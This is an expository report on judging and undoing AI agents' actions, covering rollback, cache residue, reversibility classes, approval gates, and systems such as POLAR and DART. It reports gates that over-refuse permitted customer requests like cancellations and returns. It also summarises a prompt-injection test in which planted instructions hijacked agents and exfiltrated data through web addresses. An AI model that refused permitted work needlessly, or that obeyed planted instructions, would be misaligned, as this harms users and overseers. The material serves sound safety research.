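ChronoMem saves a copy of the whole memory at each write. A user can ask in ordinary language to go back, and the system searches descriptions of the saved versions for the one the user means. After the rollback, the agent reads only from that version. This removes beliefs formed later, but it also discards any good information saved since then, as restoring a database snapshot does. If the agent placed an order after that version was saved, it may lose its record of the order and place it again.

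### Deleted text on the model server

Deleting part of a conversation doesn't always remove its influence on the model. As a model reads text, the server can store intermediate calculations in a key/value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. If an application deletes a rejected exchange from its transcript but keeps using the same cache, the model continues from calculations that include the deleted text.

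Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested this with a simulated agent that had to send a file to an approved recipient. A rejected part of the conversation named someone else. After deleting that part, they gave the model the same new text in two conditions, one with the old cache and one with a cache rebuilt from the remaining conversation.

They tested 63 combinations of model, wording and source of the rejected text, using seven open-weight models. The agent sent the file to the wrong recipient in 25 combinations with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. When they replaced the wrong recipient in the rejected text with neutral text of the same length, all 25 errors disappeared, so the deleted content must have caused them.

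Two models made the error in all nine of their combinations, while three never made it. The researchers chose the combinations, so 25 out of 63 is not an estimate of how often the error happens in real use.

LangGraph's own rollback function removed the rejected text from the saved conversation as intended, but the agent still chose the wrong recipient in 25 of 45 combinations across five models. LangGraph doesn't guarantee that a rollback will restore the server's cache. In a separate test on the same five models, an instruction to distrust rejected content reduced the errors only from 25 to 14, so such an instruction is a poor substitute for rebuilding the cache.

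The problem arises only when an application keeps using a cache tied to the old session. Many servers avoid it because they reuse stored calculations only where they match the text in the new request. Zhang and Yang did not establish how commercial providers' hidden caches behave.

### Compensations have effects of their own

When an outside effect remains after a rollback, someone may have to compensate for it. The agent can't do so reliably if its restored context no longer includes the effect. To recover the second $500 from Bob, the agent needs to know that it paid him twice. It also needs the transfer's reference number, which the rollback may have removed.

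Even with the right details, the compensation can fail. The bank may need Bob's consent to return the money, or he may have closed the account. A hotel may refuse to cancel a booking after its deadline. The agent then has to report both the mistake and the failed correction, and a person may have to negotiate with Bob or the hotel.

A compensating action can succeed and still cost money. Suppose an agent sends a $500 payment abroad and then gets it refunded, and the bank takes 1% each time it converts the currency. Even if the exchange rate doesn't move, the customer gets back only about $490. A log might still record the refund as complete.

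Compensations can also draw attention to a mistake that few people had noticed. If an agent creates a calendar event by accident and then cancels it, the calendar service may email a cancellation notice to every guest. Guests who hadn't read the invitation then learn of the meeting from the notice. Suppressing the notice would spare them the interruption, but guests who had read the invitation would still expect to attend.

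Finally, an agent that crashes while compensating and is then restored can compensate twice. Subtracting 100 corrects the stock count from 125 to 25, but subtracting it again takes the count to −75. Writing 25 twice would be harmless if nothing else changed, but if a colleague recorded another sale between the two writes, the second would erase that sale from the count.

The supplier can avoid both errors in its own database by saving a marker for the correction in the same transaction as the subtraction. A restored agent that tries again finds the marker and stops. The supplier has to rely on the bank to recognise a repeated refund, so the agent must send the same reference number both times.

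## Classifying actions by reversibility before they run

The problems described so far all begin after a tool call has run. An operator can step in earlier with a gate, a check that allows, delays or refuses a call before it takes effect. If the gate can estimate how hard each call would be to undo, it can allow the calls that are easy to undo and hold the rest for a person to review.

Methods for estimating an action's reversibility before it runs differ mainly in the information they use. Some look up the tool in a table that people wrote in advance. Others search for calls that would reverse the proposed one. Still others have a language model read the call and judge whether its effects can be undone.

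### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort calls into five classes, R0 to R4. They have also compiled a registry that lists the class of each of 536 real tools on 20 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents.

| Class | What it covers | Default policy | Tools in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Calls that change nothing outside the agent | Act without asking | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Calls that meet the three conditions for exact restoration | Act, then notify | 31 |
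| R2, compensable | Calls that a known further action can offset, at a limited cost and with a result the owner accepts | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Calls whose recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Calls that disclose information to outsiders, destroy something for good or have another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone | 115 |

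A person can still authorise an R4 call. R3 also covers changes to access rights, passwords and service availability, even when the change is easy to reverse. A call with several effects gets the class of its worst effect. Calls are classified on the assumption that the tool works properly and does what the agent asked.

The classes measure how recoverable an action is, not how harmful it is. A birthday e-mail to a customer is R4, while a very large payment could be R2 if the recipient has agreed to refund it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend separate limits on how much damage an agent can do.

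Their software applies a simpler policy than the one in the table. It asks a person to approve every R2, R3 and R4 call. R0 and R1 calls follow the agent's existing permission settings, so even an R0 call may need approval.

### From a tool's name and arguments to a class

The classifier doesn't use a language model. It works from the tool's name, the arguments of the call and the written records:

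1. It looks up the tool's record, which gives a base class for the broadest effect the tool can have.
2. It goes through the record's rules about arguments in order, and the first rule that matches sets the class.
3. If no rule matches, or an argument is missing, the base class stands.
4. If the tool has no record, the classifier uses the tool's own annotations, provided that the operator trusts them. Otherwise the call is R4.

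For example, a file-editing tool may have an option to preview an edit without applying it. A rule can put calls that use that option in R0 while real edits keep the higher class.

A rule should lower a call's class only when it recognises a specific harmless form of call, not merely because nothing in the call looks dangerous. Database queries that read data usually start with SELECT, but Waghmare and Sufi warn against treating every SELECT query as harmless, because it can also run functions that change data.

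Their registry puts the SQLite update tool from their recovery experiments in R4, so an agent updating the building supplier's stock count with it would have to ask each time. The supplier could lower the class to R1 by declaring what it will save before each update, how it will restore those values and how long it will keep them. The software that saves the values must confirm that they are saved before the call runs, and if saving fails, the call goes back to R4. The supplier could not use such a declaration to lower the class of a disclosure.

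The classifier checks that the declaration is complete and that the copy has been confirmed, but it doesn't make the copy or check who else can see the count. If a marketplace copied the count every five minutes, the supplier's declaration would be wrong.

Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks of their rules on 40 tools, and every call got the expected class. They derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the checks show that the software follows the rules, which could still be wrong.

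### Comparing the registry with the tools' own annotations

MCP lets a tool's maker attach hints that mark it as read-only, destructive, or open-world. An open-world tool deals with things outside a closed system. Waghmare and Sufi assign read-only tools to R0 and open-world tools to R4. They assign the remaining tools to R3 if they are marked destructive and to R1 otherwise. No combination of hints gives R2, because the hints cannot indicate that a refund or cancellation exists.

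The comparison was possible for 481 of the 536 tools. The class implied by the hints matched the registry's for 363 of them and differed for 118, or about a quarter. It was higher than the registry's for 85 of the 118 and lower for the other 33.

Most of the agreement is on tools that only read. The registry puts 303 of the 481 tools in R0, and the hints match the registry on 280 of them. They match on only 83 of the other 178, which are the tools an operator has reason to worry about.

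Putting a tool in a higher class leads at worst to an unnecessary question, while putting it in a lower one may let a harmful call through. If the gate asks about everything from R2 up, classifying tools by the hints instead of the registry would add questions about 41 tools and remove questions about 20 others. Fourteen of those 20 are in R4 in the registry, and ten of the fourteen carry a read-only hint.

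Where the two sets of claims differ, either could be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi call their labels drafts, and they wrote and checked them with AI assistance. The hints have a further weakness, noted in the MCP specification. Whoever runs the server supplies them, so a malicious operator could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only.

### A review of 150 labels

Sufi also reviewed the labels for 150 of the tools. He rated 148 and left two, both from the payment company Stripe, undecided for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools (50.7%), were higher for 67, and were lower for six.

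Nobody has established the correct class for these tools, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the registry or the review is wrong, and this result doesn't mean the registry is right half the time. Some of the errors were in the review. In one case, the AI assistant recommended R0 for a browser search tool because it had missed an option that writes the results to a file.

The sample also overstates the disagreement, because it includes every R1 and R2 tool in the registry but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, which are easier to agree on. If each class were weighted by its size in the registry, the ratings would agree on about 74% of tools.

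The 75 matches also aren't independent agreement. Sufi, who co-authored the scheme, gave the first nine ratings one at a time, with explanations, and approved an AI's proposals in batches for the other 139. A person who approves suggestions in batches will probably accept some that they would not have reached alone. Waghmare and Sufi planned a three-rater study but didn't carry it out, and they report none of the usual statistics for agreement between raters.

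The review is more useful for where it disagrees.

| Class in the registry | Tools rated | Same class in the review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The registry and the review mostly agree on the two extreme classes and disagree on nearly everything between them. Agreement is lowest for R1, the class in which an agent may change things without asking first. The review moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to classes that require the agent to ask.

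Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to unsettled assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see the change, who would carry out the recovery and whether a possible failure should count. Closing a browser, for example, is R3 in the registry and R4 in the review. In their tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. The right class for "close the tab" therefore depends on the user's browser and editor, and the tool's name doesn't identify either.

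### Where other schemes draw the line

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the actions of agents that operate ordinary software by clicking and typing into three classes. Reversible actions, such as ticking a box on an unsubmitted form, leave nothing behind when undone. Compensatable actions have lasting effects that a second action can counterbalance. After an irreversible action, the earlier state cannot be restored.

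Their example of a compensatable action is sending a mistaken notification, which the agent can follow with a cancellation message. Waghmare and Sufi would put the same notification in R4 if it were meant for outsiders. Both positions are defensible, but an operator adopting either scheme should check how it classifies messages, because they are among the most common things agents send out.

Yang and colleagues tested their interface, which shows users these labels, with 37 people. They replayed the same recorded actions in their interface and in an ordinary chat window. People felt more in control of recovery with the new interface and trusted the agent more. Since the outcomes were identical, the added trust came from the interface. This trust is welcome if the labels are right, but a wrong "reversible" label might reassure users just as much.

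*Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies each action, then gives the whole task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1. The paper treats this ratio as fixed by the task's tools and therefore known before the agent starts. That would help an operator decide which tasks to delegate, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument rules above, under which the same tool can be harmless in one call and irreversible in the next. The paper also assumes that an operator can always roll back what an agent knows by cutting text from its context, but Zhang and Yang's experiments with old caches provide a counterexample.

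### How often a gate would interrupt

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how disruptive their gate would be by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks and counting the calls at which the gate would have paused for confirmation.

In the 1,209 ordinary runs, the five-class gate would have triggered 1,904 questions, on more than one call in five. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a question. A much simpler gate, triggered by writes but not reads, would have produced 1,895 questions. The five classes therefore didn't bring the reduction in interruptions that Waghmare and Sufi had hoped for.

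The researchers' gate did better in the other 949 runs, where an attacker had tried to control the agent by planting instructions in data it would read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could tell which action had carried it out. Their gate would have asked about all 29 actions, while the simple gate would have asked about 18 of them.

The other 11 cases depend on a rule about the agent's session. Fetching a web page is normally R0, but an agent that has just read private data can send it to whoever runs the site by putting it in the web address it requests. So once the agent has read anything, the gate raises any call that could carry data outside to R4, unless the operator has approved the destination. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web pages as ordinary reads instead, their gate also caught 18.

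A replay can't show what would have happened next. A person might have approved the attacker's action or refused a good one, and the agent might have found another way to carry out either action.

### Searching for a way back

A registry entry records a judgment someone made in advance. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) instead have software search for a way to reverse each proposed call. The search still depends on people, who write a table of inverse actions for each field, such as airline bookings. For every tool that changes something, the table states which of five relations applies. Each relation has a score between 0 and 1. The weight *w* is how confident the table's author is in the entry.

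| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses this one | *w* |
| The tool can reverse its own effect while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another action compensates, with a stated loss ℓ | *w* × (1 − ℓ) |
| The tool uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The tool has an external side effect, such as sending an e-mail | 0 |

Before each call that would change something, the system does the following:

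1. It rebuilds the current state from the database and from the calls the agent has made so far.
2. It goes through the proposed calls from last to first and looks in the table for an inverse of each, checking any conditions against the current state.
3. It scores each inverse step *u* and takes the lowest score as the score of the whole sequence π, so φ(π) = min φ(*u*).
4. It refuses the call if it finds no complete way back or if the score is below 0.80.

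Suppose an airline's agent wants to settle a complaint with three calls: changing the number of bags on a booking, moving the customer to another flight, and e-mailing them a travel certificate. The agent can change the bags back on the same booking, so with a weight of 0.99 that step scores 0.99. It can move the customer back to the old flight, but the airline may lose money on the fare. With a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, this step scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The e-mail is an external side effect and scores 0.

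The sequence scores min(0.99, 0.855, 0) = 0, and the system refuses it. Without the e-mail it would score 0.855 and go ahead.

Taking the minimum score prevents many easily reversed steps from hiding one that can't be reversed. If the system took the average, nine steps at 0.99 and one e-mail at 0 would score 0.89 and pass. But the minimum ignores losses that add up. Ten flight changes at 0.855 score the same as one, although the airline may pay ten times as much to reverse them. The system calculates a total loss, but uses it only to choose between several ways of reversing the actions.

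The scores are coarser than they look. Among 979 sequences that the system approved, Kang and colleagues found only four distinct scores: 1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. Each derives from a few numbers that the table's author chose. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would have rejected nearly a third of these sequences.

The system also never tests the inverse sequence it finds. It doesn't simulate the full state after the call, and Kang and colleagues describe the sequence as a hypothesis that people can inspect. If the table's author forgets that a tool also sends an e-mail, the system may approve the call because its other effect is reversible.

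### POLAR's results

Kang and colleagues tested the system on tau-squared-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They used six models and attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and business, with and without the gate. The table shows how the gate changed mean reward, the benchmark's score for completing tasks correctly.

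| Business | Models that gained | Models that lost | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 | 2 | 0.182 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.119 (Qwen3.5-27B) |
| Retail | 1 | 5 | 0.029 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.242 (gpt-oss-120B) |
| Telecom | 3 | 2 | 0.053 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.060 (Qwen3.5-27B) |

Reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations and hardly changed in one. The two models that were strongest without the gate, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, lost reward in five of their six tests. Even these two are small by 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence of how the gate would affect a leading model.

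In retail, the gate mostly blocked order cancellations and returns or exchanges of delivered goods, because the table lists these as external side effects. This explains the losses there, since customers often request these actions and an agent that won't perform them fails the task, even if refusing is safe.

The gains may have little to do with the search for a way to undo each change. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues limited the search to exact inverses. The airline table contains none, so the gate refused nearly every change. Reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same series of tests. The difference is well within the margin of error, so refusing almost everything worked about as well as the full system. One possible reason is that a weak agent often makes changes it shouldn't, so it scores better if it makes none.

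Reward also doesn't measure prevented harm. The gate refused 1,745 calls, and nobody has checked which of them would have hurt anyone. A refusal that saved a customer from a serious mistake looks the same in the log as one that only annoyed them. To find out whether the gate prevents harm, someone would have to label the refused calls independently and compare the system with a gate that refuses every change.

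### Learned estimates and language models

Researchers had earlier tried to have programs learn reversibility for themselves through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Waghmare and Sufi cite a 2017 method that also trains the program to return to its starting point, so that it can avoid situations it can't reliably leave. They also cite relative reachability, which penalises a program for cutting itself off from states it could otherwise still reach.

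Kang and colleagues mention a 2021 method that estimates which of two situations comes first. If one always comes before the other, as a whole cup comes before a broken one, the change probably can't be reversed.

Trial and error works best where mistakes do no harm, as when a simulated robot breaks cups. The supplier's agent can't e-mail a thousand customers just to learn that e-mails can't be recalled. The newer systems for tool-using agents therefore rely on tables written by people, as above, or on language models, whose training already covers in general terms what sending an e-mail involves.

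A language model can also read more than the call itself. Cursor uses a small model to review its coding agent's actions and decide whether to allow them. A command such as "python script.py" runs whatever is in the file, so the model can open the file before it decides. Whether to allow a command is a different question from whether anyone could undo it, but a reversibility classifier would need to open the file for the same reason.

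### The share of actions that are irreversible

The published estimate with the largest sample also comes from a language model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 998,481 tool calls, sampled at random from those that customers' agents made through its public interface. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify each call using the available context, including the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer.

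The figure is probably right that such calls are a small minority, but there are several reasons not to lean on it too heavily:

- Claude judged each call in isolation, because Anthropic can't reliably link calls into sessions. It couldn't see whether a harmless-looking edit became permanent later, for example because another program copied it.
- Anthropic can't tell real actions from simulated ones. Some of the irreversible calls may have happened only in a test.
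- Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where agents edit the same files again and again. An agent that makes hundreds of small edits counts for far more in the sample than one that sends a single contract.
- Claude can misjudge context. When it classified the same calls for human involvement, it sometimes found a person where there was none.

The figure is compatible with the registry's, which puts 21.5% of its tools in R4, because the first is based on calls and the second on tools. An agent may use its e-mail tool once a day but read files every few seconds.

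A small share of calls can still affect a large share of tasks. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 calls would include at least one irreversible call with probability 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Real calls aren't independent, since an agent that answers customers' e-mails will make many irreversible calls and one that tidies code may make none. The true share of tasks is therefore probably lower, but it can't be determined from Anthropic's data.

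The share may also change as people give agents other work. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 publicly available MCP tools and used download counts to estimate which ones people use. Tools that directly modify something, rather than read or analyse it, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of them support work of medium importance, such as editing files, and many file edits are easy to undo. But tools for financial transactions are also spreading quickly, and payments are much harder to reverse.

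## Whether reversibility can be judged at the point of action

Most gates rely on local judgement, which means deciding whether a proposed call is reversible from the call, its arguments and the state visible to the agent or its gate at that moment. The simplest example is a baseline that Kang and colleagues used when testing POLAR. A language model receives the tool's name and arguments and answers in one word whether anyone could undo or compensate for the call.

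*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) applies local judgement to every call an agent makes. The software that runs the calls treats a call as reversible if it changes a single object and the software can restore that object from a recent snapshot without outside help. A file write is reversible if the software holds it in memory until someone confirms it, but an e-mail or a public post is not. The rule is clear and easy to apply. It covers the saved copy and the authority to restore it, but not whether anyone else has seen the change.

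### Two worlds that look the same

A simple argument shows that no local judge can always be right:

1. In each of two worlds, an agent proposes to add 100 to a stock count of 40, which is a mistake. The tool, the arguments and everything that the agent and its gate can see are identical.
2. In the first world, nobody reads the count before the supplier rolls back the change at 09:40. In the second, an online marketplace copies the count every five minutes and accepts an order for 80 units at 09:35.
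3. A local judge has the same information in both worlds, so it gives the same verdict.
4. The supplier can fully undo the change in the first world. In the second, correcting the count doesn't cancel the order, which the marketplace would have refused if the count had still been 40.
5. The verdict is therefore wrong in one of the two worlds.

A judge that always answered "irreversible" would never mistake an irreversible action for a reversible one, but it would have to give that answer for every change that someone might be reading, and the gate would stop almost everything. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the judge would still be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. A more capable model might guess that a building supplier probably sells online, which would improve its estimate of the risk, but it still couldn't tell which world it was in.

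Looking up who subscribes to the count is worth doing, because it lets the gate detect the marketplace and tell the two worlds apart. But the gate still couldn't distinguish two worlds that differ only in whether a price-comparison site copies the marketplace, or whether a colleague has the count open on a screen. The argument fails only if the system rules out hidden readers altogether, and nothing in the call or its parameters can establish that.

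Researchers in automated planning, who study how programs choose sequences of actions, have a definition that makes the same point. *Determining ActionReversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) defines reversibility relative to a set of states *S*. Let *a*[*s*] be the state that results from taking action *a* in state *s*. The action is uniformly *S*-reversible if there is one sequence of actions π such that

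π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*

for every state *s* in *S* where the action is possible. The same undo sequence has to work in all of them.

If a state consists only of the stock count, adding 100 is reversible, because subtracting 100 always restores the old number. Suppose some states also include a marketplace that receives a message about every change. Subtracting 100 then restores the count, but the marketplace has still received two messages. A judge that can't tell whether the marketplace exists has to include both kinds of state in *S*, so subtracting 100 no longer reverses the addition for every state in *S*.

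The outcome of an undo step may also be uncertain. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) distinguishes weak reversibility, where each outcome can be undone if events go well, from strong reversibility, where a policy guarantees the reversal. The order for 80 units might be weakly reversible, since the buyer may agree to cancel, but it isn't strongly reversible if the buyer can keep refusing. The paper proposes using recoverability to set the limits of an agent's autonomy. Weak reversibility seems too lenient for that purpose because it includes any action whose undo might work.

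### The moment of rollback

Even a gate with a complete list of readers would need the time of the rollback to judge whether an action is reversible. The table shows the effects of the supplier's mistake through the morning, excluding the marketplace order.

| Time of rollback | What has happened since 09:00 | What the supplier can undo |
|---|---|---|
| 09:01 | Nobody has read the count | Everything |
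| 09:06 | The marketplace has copied the count | The count, and the listing at the next copy, but not what shoppers saw |
| 09:21 | A colleague has recorded a sale | The count, if the supplier subtracts 100 instead of writing back 40 |
| 09:31 | A salesperson has promised a builder 60 units | The count, but not the promise |
| 09:40 | The builder has turned down another supplier | The count, but neither the promise nor the builder's lost alternative |

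The agent's action at 09:00 did not change afterwards, so reversibility depends on the action's consumers and the moment of rollback as well as the action itself. One could write it as *R*(*a*, *C*, *t*), where *a* is the action, *C* is everyone who reads or uses the result, and *t* is the time of the rollback. When the agent acts, the gate has access to *a* and perhaps part of *C*, but *t* can't be known yet because it depends on how long someone takes to notice the mistake.

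A gate with data on how often people open a record could estimate the risk that someone sees a mistake in it before it is corrected. Suppose people open the record at random, once every 20 minutes on average. The chance that nobody has opened it *t* minutes after the mistake is then e^(−*t*/20), which is 95% after one minute, 61% after ten and 14% after forty. The label "reversible" would therefore be reasonable if someone caught the mistake at once, but poor if they caught it forty minutes later.

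Some residue shrinks with time, as when the marketplace replaces its copy, a cached page expires, or a buyer cancels for reasons of their own. But under Waghmare and Sufi's strict condition, that no outsider has seen the change, an action never becomes exactly restorable again once an outsider has seen it. Other limits are known in advance, such as a backup's expiry date or the deadline for cancelling a hotel room for free, and a gate can include these in its verdict.

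*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that withdraws permission for a pending action if the information behind that permission changes, then either holds the action or refers it to a person. Just before the action runs, the system also checks that the permission is still current. This would help if the marketplace subscribed while the agent was waiting for approval, but not if it subscribed a minute after the action ran.

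### Reversibility as a property of the tools

Two proposals from 2026 are more optimistic about knowing in advance whether an action can be reversed. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang argue that an agent's tools limit how well it can adapt when a user changes the instructions mid-task. They classify actions as idempotent (leaving the outside world unchanged), reversible, compensable or irreversible. They define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its tools that are idempotent or reversible. If the supplier's agent can read the count, change the count, draft a message and send it, the ratio is 3/4.

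Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new instructions, it can't avoid the cost of compensating for that action. If the conflicting action is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions at all. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions, but they are useful in practice because they imply that a better model or planner can't remove these costs after the fact, whereas a company can reduce them by offering tools with better ways to cancel.

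The idea was tested with simulated tools in 1,008 runs, in which a user changed the request after the agent had begun to act. The proposed method went back only as far as the earliest lasting action that conflicted with the change. It scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps. Starting over scored 3.17 but discarded an average of 11.41 steps.

The ratio itself predicted difficulty less well. When every tool was reversible, the method scored 0.19 below an ideal agent that knew about the change from the start. The gap grew to 0.77 at a ratio of 0.75, consistent with the theory, but narrowed to 0.44 at a ratio of 0.25.

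Every simulated tool came with its reversibility class, so the experiment couldn't expose a wrong label. The ratio is also the same in both stock-count worlds, because the marketplace isn't one of the agent's tools. Zhai and colleagues give creating and deleting a file as an example of a reversible pair. This is correct until someone else adds to the file, because deleting it then removes their work too.

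The paper also derives that a run of *n* actions will include, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × *n* actions with unavoidable costs. Because the ratio counts tools instead of calls, this holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. With a ratio of 3/4, the average would be at least 25 in a run of 100. But an agent could change the count 99 times and send one message, and by the paper's own classes only the message would carry such a cost.

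### Saving a copy first

The design in *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) saves the affected state before any destructive action instead of predicting whether the action can be undone. It follows the principle that "No action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible." A component called Chronicle copies a file's contents and metadata before the agent overwrites or deletes it, and the user can restore the copy with a command.

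The principle holds fairly well for files on one person's own computer, the setting Fokou's software is built for. Fokou acknowledges that it doesn't extend to sent e-mails, published messages or calls to other companies' services, and recommends requiring human approval for such irreversible actions.

But people outside the system may read a file that it controls. If a folder synchronises with a colleague's laptop, the colleague may read the wrong version before the user restores the right one. Chronicle also has to identify what the agent is about to change before it can save it. This is easy when the agent asks to delete a named file, but harder when it runs a script. Fokou says that the system doesn't inspect a script's contents before running it.

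The copies also expire. By default, the software keeps at most 100 of them, for up to 30 days. An agent that overwrites 20 files an hour will reach the 100-copy limit in five hours. If the software discards the oldest copies first, an edit that could be undone in the morning might be permanent by evening, even if nobody outside had seen it.

Fokou's experiments measure how well the system blocks harmful calls, how often it blocks legitimate ones and how long its checks take. They don't measure how often a restore succeeds or what it leaves behind, so they don't test the principle.

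### When a possible rollback makes sense

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *DART* when a rollback that the software can carry out is also valid, given what has already happened downstream. In their example, an agent arranges a meeting. Its first subtask checks three people's calendars and proposes times, and its second picks a time and sends the invitations. The first subtask then turns out to have used outdated calendar data. The software can easily roll it back and run it again, but the invitations have already gone out, and the new proposed times may not include the one in the invitations.

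DART is a program that runs alongside an agent whose developers have set out its workflow as explicit steps. When a subtask fails, DART looks for a saved point to return to. The developers nominate possible points in advance, and each has to pass four tests:

- The software can identify exactly which run of which subtask it is restoring.
- The subtask had reached a complete result at that point, with no choice still pending.
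- Going back repeats only that subtask and not unrelated earlier work.
- The developers' policy allows a rollback across the effects involved.

DART also checks for other subtasks that have used the result. Developers declare what each subtask may read and write. If W(*p*) is what subtask *p* writes and R(*q*) is what subtask *q* reads, then *q* depends on *p* whenever

W(*p*) ∩ R(*q*) ≠ ∅,

that is, whenever the two sets have something in common. In the meeting example, both contain the list of proposed times. If *q* has already committed, DART refuses to roll back *p* alone. It returns to the most recent saved point that passes every check, and if there is none, it reruns the whole task.

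Yang and colleagues prove that this refusal is necessary. A system that rolls back *p* without compensating for or cancelling a committed *q* can't guarantee a valid result. The proof assumes that *q*'s result depends on *p*'s output, which the rollback removes. The outcome may still be valid by luck, for instance if the second search proposes the same meeting time as the first.

DART also comes with a proof that no committed subtask loses its support when DART allows a rollback, provided the declared reads and writes include all the real ones. Developers can guard against omissions by declaring extra reads and writes, but DART will then refuse some harmless rollbacks. For example, it would probably treat the supplier's sale of 15 units as dependent on the wrong count, although the sale was genuine.

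One experiment compared DART with a system built from LangGraph's own tools for saving and restoring runs. It used two tasks, navigation and filling in a schedule, each with two kinds of failure. Both systems recovered in three of the four cases. In the fourth, a scheduling task where later work had already been committed, the LangGraph system never succeeded, while DART recovered by repeating one action, which took about a second. Rerunning the task from the start also worked, but it took a median of 25.5 repeated actions and about 33 seconds.

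In a separate demonstration, the researchers asked DART to roll back a time-slot choice that two later steps had used, and it blocked the request. With its check for later steps that depend on a choice switched off, DART allowed the rollback and discarded both steps. A reconstruction of LangGraph's restore also invalidated both steps. These tests show that saved checkpoints alone don't prevent the problem, but the researchers built the system and chose the failures, so the tests don't measure how often LangGraph's users run into it.

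DART is good evidence that judging reversibility requires information from after the action, since it waits until the rollback is due and can then check which later steps have committed. But it covers only the consumers that developers have declared, which would leave out the builder and the marketplace. It also responds only to visible failures such as errors and timeouts, and the agent's wrong stock count produced neither.

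In Yang and colleagues' own example, rerunning the whole task could send everyone a second invitation while the first was still in their calendars, yet they describe this fallback as always safe.

### What a gate can know for certain

A gate can sometimes identify an irreversible action with certainty. If a call successfully sends a price list to customers, people outside the company will have received it, and no later event can change that. This judgment doesn't require information about other readers or the time of the rollback.

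Other judgments that an action is irreversible are only cautious. For example, a file may turn out to be recoverable after an agent deletes what looks like the last copy, because a colleague kept another.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences as well as its command. Its example is that reverting a file on one's own machine doesn't withdraw a release. A gate that follows this advice would classify two identical file edits differently if only one of them triggered a release.

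To certify that an action is reversible, someone has to enforce conditions that rule out hidden consumers:

- Isolation. Until a stated deadline, nobody outside the recovery boundary can read the changed state, and the change can't trigger a message to anyone.
- Exclusive access. Nobody else can write to that state before the deadline.
- Saved state. The system has confirmed a full copy before the action runs, and the operator has the authority to write it back.
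- A deadline. The verdict states how long the other conditions will last.

If all of these hold and the operator writes the copy back in time, the state inside the boundary is exactly what it was before the action, and there was no intervening work to lose. Nobody outside the boundary has received anything that depended on the action, so everyone has behaved as they would have without it. The action's only lasting effect is therefore the time and computing power it used. The two-worlds argument no longer applies, because enforced isolation excludes the world with the marketplace.

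The isolation boundary has to include the agent's own memory, or the agent may keep a false belief after it leaves. The boundary must also cover requests that seem only to read, since fetching a web page gives the site's owner information.

Fokou's software tests part of its isolation each time it starts. The agent's process tries several things that should fail, such as writing to the computer's files and opening a forbidden network connection, and the software won't start if any of them succeeds. An operator who wanted to certify reversibility would need a similar test for everyone who could read the changed files, because a settings file that describes a folder as private isn't enough.

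An agent can meet all the conditions when it drafts next month's price list in a sealed sandbox, but not when it changes the stock count, which the supplier keeps in a shared database so that other people and programs can read it. Many of the most useful things an agent does have the same problem, because their value comes from someone else using the result.

### Small errors in large numbers

When nobody enforces these conditions, "reversible" is an estimate, and some of the estimates will be wrong. Suppose that 0.1% of the actions labeled reversible have serious effects that remain after the action is undone. An operator whose agents take 10,000 such actions will see 10 of these cases on average. If the actions are independent, the chance of seeing none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%.

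| Share of labelled actions that leave serious residue | Average number in 10,000 actions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 0.01% | 1 | about 63% |
| 0.1% | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 100 | almost certain |

The 0.1% is an illustration, not a measurement. An action usually causes this kind of trouble only if it was a mistake and its rollback then fell short. If 2% of an agent's actions are mistakes and 5% of those have serious effects that remain after rollback, the combined rate is 0.1% of actions. An operator can lower this rate by reducing mistakes, catching them sooner or labelling actions more accurately.

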